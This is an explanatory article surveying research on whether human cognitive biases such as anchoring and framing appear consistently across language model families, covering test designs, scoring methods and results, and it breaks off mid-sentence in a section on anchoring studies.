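# Are human cognitive biases inherited from pretraining shared uniformly across language model families?

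## What does it mean for a language model to have a human cognitive bias?

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not affect the answer. Psychologists have documented many such biases in people. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, and many of them make errors similar to people's on similar questions. Several companies build these models, each with its own data and training methods. Experiments can investigate whether different companies' models share the same biases, and why, once researchers define what counts as a bias and what counts as a match.

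A cognitive bias is a systematic error. If a thousand people guess the length of a river, their random errors largely cancel out, but a bias pushes most of the guesses in the same direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the subject its modern form. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate uncertain quantities with heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work well but sometimes fail in a predictable direction.

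Anchoring is one such failure, in which a person's estimate drifts towards a number they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune for participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example, in which someone reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and then guesses that the state has a few hundred thousand residents, when it has more than 20 million.

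A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same facts are worded differently. A shop that charges more for card payments than for cash can call the difference a cash discount or a credit-card surcharge. The prices are the same either way, but customers are more willing to give up a discount than to pay a surcharge, so the credit-card industry asked for the word "discount". *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) includes this example and a more famous one about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of respondents preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the options were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the same certain outcome, worded as 400 people dying.

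Tversky and Kahneman called these effects large but "by no means universal", and 28% of the first group had taken the gamble. The human direction of a bias, which is the way the biasing element moves people, therefore describes groups rather than every person in them. Tversky and Kahneman also declined to call every such reversal irrational, since looking at a problem from all sides takes effort.

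Cognitive bias concerns how a question is presented, unlike social bias, which is prejudice based on who is being judged, such as their gender or ethnicity. The two categories overlap slightly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between them but includes stereotyping and in-group bias among the 30 cognitive biases it tests.

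### How a model is made, and what it can be said to "have"

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first training stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of mostly human-written text through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue a passage convincingly, but it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation.

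Post-training is all the training that turns the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. Preference training rewards the responses that people, or a model used in their place, prefer, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many recent models also go through reasoning training, which teaches them to write out their working before they answer. A human-like bias could in principle come from either pretraining or post-training, because people wrote most of the pretraining text and also write sample answers and rate responses for post-training.

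A model family is a set of models from one developer with a shared ancestry, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Families are not entirely separate, because developers can train one model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation, and the other model may belong to a competitor.

In an early use of psychology experiments on language models, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022), OpenAI's GPT-3 was given twelve classic problems. It solved six, and all twelve answers were ones a person might have given. In a separate set of gambles, it showed three of six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, including a framing effect. But small changes in wording made its answers much worse, and Binz and Schulz warned that the classic problems might have been in its training text.

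A language model might show a human bias without the feelings that help explain it in people. Psychologists often explain framing effects by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and they treat that tendency as partly a matter of feeling. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) assume that a language model has no such feelings and describe how it could learn the effect from text. Phrases about mortality trouble people, who then write cautious or disapproving things. If the pattern is regular enough, a model can learn to link the phrase to the disapproval without having the emotional reaction that connects them in people.

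Their anchoring experiment fits that account. They asked ChatGPT to think of a random number, either between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200, then to say whether a bartender in Memphis owned more or fewer books than that, and finally to estimate how many he owned. The mean estimates were 20.8 after a low number and 106.0 after a high one. People given nearly the same instructions averaged 22.5 and 80.5. Different processes could produce similar outputs, so "this model has an anchoring bias" is best read as a claim that the model's answers move towards an irrelevant number when one appears.

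### The control prompt and the treatment prompt

To detect a shift, a researcher needs to know what the model would have answered without the biasing element. The standard test therefore uses two prompts. The control prompt describes a decision, and the treatment prompt adds the biasing element and ideally changes nothing else.

In one of Malberg and colleagues' anchoring items, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The control prompt gives the model eleven allocation levels to choose from, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt adds only one question before the choice: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The model answers each prompt in a separate call, so it cannot use one prompt to make its answer to the other consistent. Because a model may also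 favour options by their position in a list, Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

The design assumes that the added element is irrelevant. This holds for the disease problem, because saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as 400 dying. Anchors are less clear-cut. Everyone could see that the wheel of fortune was random, but a sensible reader might take a number in a budget question as a hint about what is normal. Suri and colleagues asked for a random number to weaken that reading. Some apparent anchoring on budget questions, in both models and people, could be reasonable deference to the person asking.

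### The signed score and the resistance score

The two sets of answers still have to become a number. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, puts each prompt to a model ten times, averages the option numbers it chooses, and computes

s = k(mean treatment − mean control)/(n − 1)

The number of answer options is n, so the largest possible shift is n − 1. The factor k is +1 if the biasing element moves people up the scale and −1 if it moves them down. Suppose the mean answer on an 11-point scale is 5.0 without an anchor and 6.6 with a high one. The shift is 1.6 out of a possible 10, and k is +1, so s = 0.16.

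Now suppose people rate a drug lower when its leaflet gives the death rate instead of the survival rate, so k is −1. If the same change lowers a model's mean rating on a 7-point scale from 5.0 to 3.5, then s = −1 × (−1.5)/6 = 0.25. The score is again positive because the model's ratings shifted in the same direction as people's. A score of 0 means no average shift, and a negative score means the bias is reversed, with the irrelevant element shifting the model's answers in the opposite direction from people's.

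Bias scores should keep their signs when they are averaged, because dropping the signs makes random answers look like bias. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picks its options at random. Its signed scores are near zero across biases, as they should be, but the mean absolute value of its scores is 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the 20 real models. By that measure, the dummy is more biased than any real model in the study. Repeated sampling, as in Kraishan's design, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

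Studies also score bias in different units, so the direction of a bias can be compared across them more safely than its size. Malberg and colleagues divide the shift by the larger of the two answers, while Kraishan divides it by the length of the scale. On Malberg's 7-point scale, a move from 1 to 3 scores 0.67 and a move from 5 to 7 scores 0.29, but Kraishan's formula gives 0.33 for both. *CogBias* (2026) reports the shift on its judgement tasks in percentage points.

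Knipper and colleagues instead sort every answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, and a model's resistance score is the share of its answers not marked as biased. In one of their examples, the choice is between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, since the first surgeon's patients survive 89% of the time. The calculation uses no control answer.

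Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, answer an anchoring question with eleven options and a high anchor. A scorer marks any answer of 6 or more as biased. Without the anchor, both models always choose option 4. With it, Alder still chooses 4 and Birch drops to 1. Neither reaches 6, so both get a perfect resistance score of 1.0. Their signed scores are 0 for Alder and −0.3 for Birch. The irrelevant number moves Birch's answers by nearly a third of the scale, but the resistance score does not capture this because the answers move away from the anchor. Kraishan makes the same point about real results, where a finding that models resist framing and a finding that they reverse it can both be true.

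A model can also raise its resistance by giving irrelevant answers, since these don't count as biased. And an item like the one about the surgeons partly tests whether the model can subtract 11 from 100. Resistance is still useful for estimating how often an assistant will make the typical human mistake, but it can't show whether two models share a bias, since it doesn't distinguish Alder from Birch.

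### Three meanings of "shared uniformly"

In the loosest sense, models share a bias if their answers shift in the same direction. Models that score +0.05 and +0.40 on anchoring would share the bias, since both shift towards the anchor.

Saying that models share a bias of the same size is a much stronger claim, and it is far from true of those two models. Kraishan reports that for four of six biases the sign was the same in every model tested, while the size varied by family. Any claim about size also has to allow for chance. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) repeated the same post-training on the same base models with different random seeds, and the bias scores varied somewhat between runs. Models from two developers should not be expected to agree more closely than those repeated runs do.

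The remaining reading concerns the whole bias profile, meaning a model's scores on many biases. Itzhak and colleagues write it as a vector with one entry per bias. One model might score 0.40 on anchoring and 0.10 on framing, while another scores 0.10 on anchoring and 0.40 on framing. Both models show both biases in the same direction, and both average 0.25, but the difference in anchoring would matter a great deal to someone choosing between them for price estimates.

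Whether two models have the same bias profile depends on how the profiles are compared. The profiles (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) correlate perfectly, though the second model is twice as biased on every measure. Malberg and colleagues group models by straight-line distance, which would treat these two profiles as different.

All three readings compare models with one another, which doesn't show whether the models behave like people. Every family might, for example, take the gamble where people take the sure thing. Neither agreement among models nor agreement with people establishes that pretraining is the cause.

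### Four possible causes of agreement

When models from different developers show the same bias, the first explanation that comes to mind is shared training text. Developers draw on the same internet and many of the same books, which contain millions of biased human judgements and textbook accounts of the experiments that exposed them.

Shared post-training practices could also make model families agree. Developers use similar methods, sometimes train on the same instruction datasets or on outputs from one another's models, and may reward much the same idea of a sensible answer.

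A model's design, as well as its training text, might contribute to its biases. Most leading language models are transformers, which use an attention mechanism to weigh the different parts of the input against each other. An anchor in the prompt is available to that mechanism whatever text the model learned from. The way researchers generate answers at inference, when the model is running and no longer being trained, may add other effects that models share, for instance through the setting that controls how random the word choices are.

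Some studies also use the same tests. Kraishan's 30 items come from Malberg and colleagues' collection, and so do 30 of the 32 biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured. OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in the details of that collection's scenarios. If an item's wording favours one answer for reasons unrelated to the bias, it can push every model the same way, and the result will look like a shared bias.

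## How similar are the biases of models from different developers?

Models from different developers tend to have the same strong and weak points, but the strength of each bias varies widely, and the developer is only one reason. A small and a large model from the same developer often differ more than two large models from different developers. Adding detail to a prompt can also affect bias as much as switching developers.

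### Twenty models and thirty biases

Malberg and colleagues ran a broad early comparison in 2024. From a list of 188 known biases, they selected 30 of the most discussed in management research. They wrote a pair of prompt templates for each bias and applied each pair five times to each of 200 workplace decisions, for a total of 30,000 tests. They checked 300 of these by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result. The 20 models they tested came from eight developers, were released between 2023 and autumn 2024, and ranged from one billion to 405 billion weights.

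Every bias appeared in at least some of the models, and most of the average scores were in the human direction. Two averages were strongly reversed, with the models leaning towards change on both tests. These tests measured status quo bias, which is people's tendency to prefer the current state of affairs, and the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen.

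The models had similar scores for information bias, the tendency to seek more information even when it can't affect the decision. All 20 scored between 0.29 and 0.70. Scores varied much more for the bandwagon effect, the tendency to do what other people are doing, from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Much of this variation was between models in the same family. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.71 and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.19, while Mistral Large scored 0.54, compared with Mistral Small's 0.01.

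Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B all had a mean absolute score of 0.32, but they differed on survivorship bias, the tendency to draw lessons only from cases that succeeded. On that bias, Gemini scored 0.72, GPT-4o mini scored 0.30 and Qwen scored 0.48.

Malberg and colleagues also grouped the models by bias profile. Some models from the same family fell into the same group, including the two Gemma models and the two WizardLM models, so family had some influence. Four of the largest models, from several developers, also had similar profiles. However, the overall amount of bias had no clear relationship to a model's size or general ability. The smallest Llama model had one of the lowest totals, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests, so its low score is weak evidence of good judgement.

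### Shared weak points in 45 models

Knipper and colleagues tested more models on fewer biases. Their 45 models were released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates covering eight biases, and a simple program filled each template with 25 sets of names and numbers. They gave the models every scenario at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts per model. They repeated the whole set for 20 of the models at several temperatures, settings that control randomness, and collected more than 2.8 million responses in total.

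The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives resistance scores, where higher means less biased, for five larger models from five developers. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores across all 45 models.

| Bias | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | All 45 models |
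|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.864 | 0.983 | 0.914 | 0.403–1.000 |
| Availability | 0.963 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.493–0.982 |
| Interpretation | 0.847 | 0.727 | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.638 | 0.208–0.874 |
| Anchoring | 0.786 | 0.808 | 0.787 | 0.650 | 0.761 | 0.493–0.808 |
| Framing | 0.810 | 0.679 | 0.745 | 0.697 | 0.558 | 0.132–0.941 |
| Prospect theory | 0.752 | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0.635 | 0.626 | 0.334–0.806 |
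| Overattribution | 0.894 | 0.648 | 0.540 | 0.837 | 0.669 | 0.301–0.894 |
| Representativeness | 0.527 | 0.406 | 0.546 | 0.506 | 0.405 | 0.275–0.719 |
| Average | 0.821 | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.740 | 0.694 | 0.427–0.822 |

All five models do best on the same two biases, confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) and availability bias (the tendency to judge an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind). All five also have representativeness among their two worst, which in these scenarios means guessing from a stereotype, such as using clothing to decide which of two people is the therapist.

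The models' rankings differ more in the middle. Across the eight biases, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.88 between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 0.57 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini and 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude. Most of the disagreement comes from overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character when circumstances might explain it. GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer about 11% of the time, its third-best result, and Claude gave it 46% of the time, its worst, which is a large gap for anyone using a model to assess job candidates.

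The models also differ far more on some biases than on others. Framing resistance ranges from 0.132 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which almost always gave the biased answer, to 0.941 for o4-mini, which almost never did. Anchoring resistance ranges only from 0.493 to 0.808 across the panel.

I would not read too much into the shared weakness on representativeness. When a question describes two people's clothes and asks about their jobs, Knipper and colleagues count "it could be either" as the unbiased answer. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so clothing is some evidence of a person's job, and a model that uses it may be reasoning sensibly. Models from different developers would then agree on this bias partly because they have learned the same facts about the world.

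### What model size explains

Developers usually put a model's size in its name, so Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion weights. In Knipper and colleagues' panel, the average resistance of the Qwen2.5 models rises with size up to 32 billion weights. It is 0.427 at 0.5 billion weights, 0.456 at 1.5 billion, 0.595 at 3 billion, 0.611 at 7 billion, 0.663 at 14 billion, and 0.694 at both 32 billion and 72 billion.

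Models from different developers differ less when they are similar in size. Four models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights average between 0.453 and 0.479, and nine models with 7 to 9 billion weights average between 0.536 and 0.646. Near 70 billion weights, Llama-3.3-70B averages 0.740 and Qwen2.5-72B averages 0.694. That gap of 0.046 is much smaller than the gap of 0.267 between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

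Size helps with some biases much more than others. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, resistance to confirmation bias rises from 0.403 to 0.914, while resistance to representativeness bias falls slightly, from 0.428 to 0.405. On anchoring, Llama-3.2-1B scores about the same as Llama-3.3-70B (0.643 and 0.650), although the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models score about 0.54. Llama-3.2-1B may score well because it gives irrelevant answers.

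Knipper and colleagues describe their headline figure for model size inconsistently, writing in one place that models above 32 billion weights reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases" and in another that they reduce it by up to 39.5%. The number equals the gap between the most and least biased models in the panel (57.3% minus 17.8%). The least biased is o4-mini, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed and which also had reasoning training, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

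Even models with the same size and ancestry can have different bias profiles. Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B and two Llama derivatives from other developers, DeepSeek-R1-L-70B and cogito-v1-L-70B, have averages between 0.735 and 0.744. But their resistance to overattribution ranges from 0.465 for the cogito model to 0.837 for Llama-3.3-70B.

The prompt also affects resistance to bias. The sparsest of the five versions contained only the question. Fuller versions added context and a clear instruction, then a list of steps, then a description of a good answer with words such as "objective" and "fair", and finally some relevant facts. With fuller prompts, average resistance across all models rose from 0.610 to 0.655, about as much as the gap between Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Resistance to availability bias rose most, from 0.722 to 0.871 at the fourth level. Resistance to overattribution fell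 from 0.667 to 0.523 at the third level, perhaps because the extra detail drew attention to the person's behaviour.

### Preferences become more human-like, beliefs more rational

Larger models do not always give less human-like answers. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. They tested a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Each model answered each question 100 times, and Bini and colleagues classified the answers as rational, human-like or other.

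Six of the questions concern preferences. In one, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing. In a second version, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. The final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the certain gain in the first and gamble in the second. The other ten questions concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and usually have an answer that one can calculate.

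On preference questions, the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older models to give a human-like answer and 23 points less likely to give a rational one. But on belief questions, they were 41 points more likely to give a rational answer. Similarly, large models were 33 points less likely than smaller ones to be rational on preferences and 24 points more likely to be rational on beliefs. They were also 22 points more likely to give human-like answers on preferences, but this difference was not statistically significant.

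Answers to the six preference questions became more human-like across the Claude models. They were mostly human-like on one question for Claude 2, three for Claude 3 Haiku and four for Claude 3 Opus. Answers to the ten belief questions became more rational across the Gemini models. They were mostly rational on two questions for Gemini 1.0 Pro, five for Gemini 1.5 Flash and all ten for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

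The model families differed in how often they gave human-like answers. On preferences, Gemini models were 17 percentage points more likely than GPT models to give them, while Claude and Llama were statistically similar to GPT. On beliefs, Llama was the outlier, 21 points more likely than GPT to give human-like answers. The four large models all preferred a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds every time, as most people do, and all avoided the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. But on a question about waiting for a reward, GPT-4 was rational in all 100 answers, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were human-like in all 100.

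Such all-or-nothing results were common, so repeating a question 100 times added little information. The evidence on preferences comes from six questions, and the wording of one could change the result for a whole family. The comparison by size is also uncertain for the closed models, because their developers don't publish the number of weights. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 and mark most of their size figures as unofficial estimates.

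Their result seems to conflict with that of Knipper and colleagues, who found that resistance on the prospect-theory scenarios rises from 0.410 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.626 in the largest. The scoring may explain the conflict. In Knipper and colleagues' example, the model chooses between 100 coins for certain and a gamble worth 150 on average, and only choosing the certain coins counts as biased. A model that gets better at arithmetic will look less biased on that question, regardless of any change in its risk preference.

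Bini and colleagues also asked six of the models to forecast a random series from a chart. Part of each value in the series carries over to the next, and people usually overestimate how much. When forecasting one step ahead, the three smaller models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all made the same mistake as people, while the three larger ones were close to correct. At five steps ahead, the larger models made it too. On this task, the model's size and the difficulty of the forecast predicted the error better than the developer did.

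### The same behaviour, different internals

*CogBias* compares three models from the second half of 2024 in more depth: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. All three chose the first option in a list of opinions 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would give 37%. They differed widely when comparing two items, with GPT-4o-mini's choice depending on the order of presentation in 30% of cases, Llama's in 56% and Qwen's in 66%. On judgement tasks, which reuse Malberg and colleagues' items, Llama had the largest average shift, at 7.7 percentage points, while Qwen, the model most affected by order in the comparisons, had the smallest, at 2.7.

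*CogBias* reports the same ordering of bias groups in all three models and interprets this as a sign of a common architecture. Elsewhere it credits regularities in the training data. The ordering doesn't show which explanation is right, and it is also shaky because each group is measured in a different unit.

The team also compared activations, the numbers each layer of a model produces while processing a prompt, in Llama and Qwen. In each model, they compared activations for prompts that encouraged a bias with those for prompts that discouraged it, and found a direction in the model's activation space associated with the difference. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart within one model with about 98% accuracy. When they applied a classifier from one model to the other, accuracy fell to 49.7%, no better than chance, and the directions in the two models were almost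 at right angles.

Llama and Qwen may still produce their biases by the same process, because two networks trained separately can store the same information along unrelated directions. But there isn't strong evidence that they do. Subtracting the bias directions from the activations reduced bias at similar rates in both models, but subtracting random directions also reduced it, and the bias directions did only 1.6% better.

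### Models released in 2025 and 2026

All the models discussed so far date from before mid-2025, and the leading models have changed a lot since then. Newer comparisons cover fewer biases, often in more specialised settings, but they show some large differences between developers.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models from five developers, which answered questions by searching small collections of invented documents. The oldest, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next, came out in autumn 2025, and the newest, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 2026. To test for confirmation bias, Xiao and Yu compared the models' accuracy with and without a wrong hypothesis from the user. The wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by 42 and 43.5 percentage points for the two GPT-5.6 models and by 34 points for Qwen3-Next. It made almost no difference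 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, but it lowered the smaller Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 15 points.

Models with the same bias went wrong at different stages. When the user supplied a wrong hypothesis, the GPT-5.6 models ran searches that were much less likely to find evidence against it. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, from two Chinese developers, found that evidence about as often as they did without the hypothesis, but their accuracy still fell by about 21 points. Deference to the user may also explain some of the effect.

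The models ranked differently on sunk cost, the tendency to persist with something because of the effort already spent. Xiao and Yu gave nine of the ten models a record of ten failed search steps and measured how much less often they switched strategy than after a neutral record of the same length. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next. For the other eight, it ranged from 0 for MiniMax M2.5 to 17.4 for GLM-5, with both GPT-5.6 models at 5 or below. A developer's model can therefore be among the most biased on one test and the least biased on another.

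Model size also predicts bias less reliably in these panels. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether the positive or negative tone of earlier messages in a conversation shifts a model's next judgement, using 12 models from late 2024 to early 2026. Among the Claude models, the effect shrank slightly with size, from 0.22 standard deviations in Haiku 4.5 to 0.17 in Opus 4.6. In Gemini 2.5, it was larger in the bigger model, although that result is based on partial data. Qwen3 4B was the only model whose judgements shifted against the conversation's tone by a statistically significant amount.

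*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports a sharper difference between developers. It tested six models, ranging from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 (2026), on counting the errors in a text after the prompt supplied a number. GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models followed the supplied number closely, while both Gemini models largely ignored it and kept undercounting. Within the GPT and Claude families, the more capable model was more sensitive to misleadingly low numbers. The sensitivity index rose from 0.75 for GPT-4o to 1.93 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.46 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

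Other results on model size and anchoring also conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) contrasts Huang and colleagues, who found less anchoring in larger models, with Lou and Sun, who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models.

*Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) tested how closely models resemble people, using the panel with the newest models. It collected answers to 11 bias questions from 914 people and 12 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in the second half of 2026. The researchers trained a standard classifier to tell the models' answers from the people's. They repeated this for each model, leaving it out of training and then testing the classifier on it. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen model response as more machine-like than a randomly chosen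 human one, so 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.993, and no model scored below 0.982.

A classifier trained on the answers of other models, including competitors', could thus recognise a company's latest model without having seen it. This is good evidence that models answer these questions more like one another than like people. It is weaker evidence about bias, because Dgani and colleagues used only one version of each question and so could not measure a shift in answers. For example, one question was how many different two-person committees a group of ten can form. A respondent who always gives the correct answer, 45, differs from most people without being biased.

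## Does anchoring appear in every model family?

Of the biases researchers have tested, anchoring is the most likely to be universal among language models. Kraishan found positive anchoring scores, between +0.11 and +0.20, in all seven models tested. Models from most developers shift their answers towards an irrelevant number in at least some experiments. But the same model can move towards the number in one experiment and away from it in another, so a single test is weak evidence of how strongly a whole family anchors.

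### Six models and a slot machine

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. DeepSeek had trained the distilled models on outputs of its reasoning model R1. All six models have seven or eight billion weights. The distilled Qwen model is a less clean comparison because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

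The 50 questions came from a collection of anchoring experiments on people. Each has a factual answer, plus a low and a high anchor. One question is how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died (78). The control prompt contains only that question. The treatment prompts add a sentence before it saying that a slot machine stopped on 64 or on 79. The slot machine's number is unrelated to Gandhi's age, so there is no good reason to treat it as a hint.

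Owusu and Feldman measured the probability each model assigned to nine candidate answers, rather than asking it to write one. For the Gandhi question, the candidates were 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A candidate's score is the average log-probability of its tokens, so that longer numbers don't score lower just for being longer. Owusu and Feldman then rescaled the nine scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

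To compare the probabilities with and without the anchor, they used the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × the sum, over all nine candidates, of |probability with the anchor − probability without it|

The distance is 0 if the anchor changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. The table works through the Gandhi question with invented probabilities for a model that is unsure of the answer.

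| Candidate age | Control prompt | Slot machine stopped on 64 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | +0.12 |
| 67 | 0.04 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| 70 | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| 72 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 74 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 76 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 77 | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 78 | 0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 79 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

The absolute changes add up to 0.36, and the total variation distance is half that, 0.18. The slot machine has moved 18% of the model's probability from some ages to others. The distance doesn't show which way the probability moved, so Owusu and Feldman also calculated the average age under each set of probabilities. In this example it falls from 75.0 to 72.7, a shift of about 3% towards the low anchor.

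The next table shows how often the real models' averages moved towards the anchor. A model that moved at random would score about 50%.

| Model | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 92% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 50% | 86% |
| Llama-8B, distilled | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen-7B, distilled | 74% | 90% |

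Both base models moved towards the anchor on at least 46 of the 50 questions, so the two families agree closely on direction before post-training. The instruction-tuned models still followed high anchors most of the time, but low anchors had a much less consistent effect. The tuned Llama model moved towards the low anchor on 32 questions, and chance alone would produce 32 or more about one time in thirty. The tuned Qwen model did so on 25, or half. Its probabilities still changed after a low anchor, but Owusu and Feldman suggest that some of this change is general instability rather than anchoring.

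Low anchors can still affect the tuned Qwen model. In Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, it anchored more strongly than the other three models tested. This version of the slot-machine test used 100 questions, listed the nine candidates in the prompt and asked for the letter of the right one. The control prompt kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs. The tuned Qwen model's average answer moved towards the low anchor by 14.1% of the range of candidates, or about two years on the Gandhi question. The base Llama model's average answer moved by 3.5%.

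The number of answer options also affected the results. The tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. With two options, it moved away from the anchor on average, by 10.5% of the range after a low number and 42.1% after a high one. The base Llama model barely changed, at 87% with two options and 85% with nine. A researcher who offered only two options would have concluded that Llama moves toward the anchor and Qwen moves away from it.

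### Certainty and accuracy

Owusu and Feldman wanted to predict which questions a model would anchor on. They defined a model's certainty as the highest probability (0.24 in the invented example) it gave to any candidate in the control prompt. They measured accuracy as the distance between the model's average answer and the truth.

Anchors shifted a model's answers less when the model was more certain. The total variation distance fell by an average of 0.037 for each one-standard-deviation rise in certainty. Once the analysis included certainty, accuracy had no detectable effect across the six models together, although it was statistically significant in the tuned Qwen model on its own. An anchor therefore shifts a model that is confidently wrong about Gandhi's age about as much as one that is confidently right. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

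Two families could differ on the same question because one is more certain of its answer. Suppose the slot machine makes 64 four times as likely relative to every other age in two models. The unsure model in the table starts with a probability of 0.04 on 64, which rises by 0.10 to 0.16/1.12, or about 0.14, after rescaling. A second model starts with 0.92 on 78 and 0.01 on each of the other ages, so its probability for 64 rises by only 0.03, to 0.04/1.03. The rise would be the same if the second model had put its 0.92 on 72, which is wrong.

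The second model looks three times as resistant, even though the anchor pushed both models equally. Its developer may simply have trained it on more text about Gandhi, and the order could flip on a question about Norwegian fjords. A difference between families on an anchoring test may therefore partly reflect differences in the models' knowledge or confidence. At the extremes, a model can show no anchoring on familiar facts and almost complete anchoring on invented ones.

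Certainty is also hard to compare between models. The link between certainty and resistance held within the Llama base model and, more weakly, within the Qwen one, but it nearly vanished when Owusu and Feldman pooled the two. Their explanation is that the same level of certainty means different things in the two models. The link was more consistent across models after post-training, but its strength still varied. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty reduced the shift by 0.084 in the tuned Qwen model and by 0.017 in the distilled one.

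### More developers, more questions

Six models from two families are too few to show whether anchoring is universal. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from seven developers, though none from Anthropic or Google. Its dataset, SynAnchors, has 100 questions, which DeepSeek-R1 drafted and people then checked and filtered.

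Sixty of the questions use Tversky and Kahneman's two-step method, with a comparison (does Norway have more or fewer than 2,500 fjords?) before the estimate. Huang and colleagues ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated an anchoring index:

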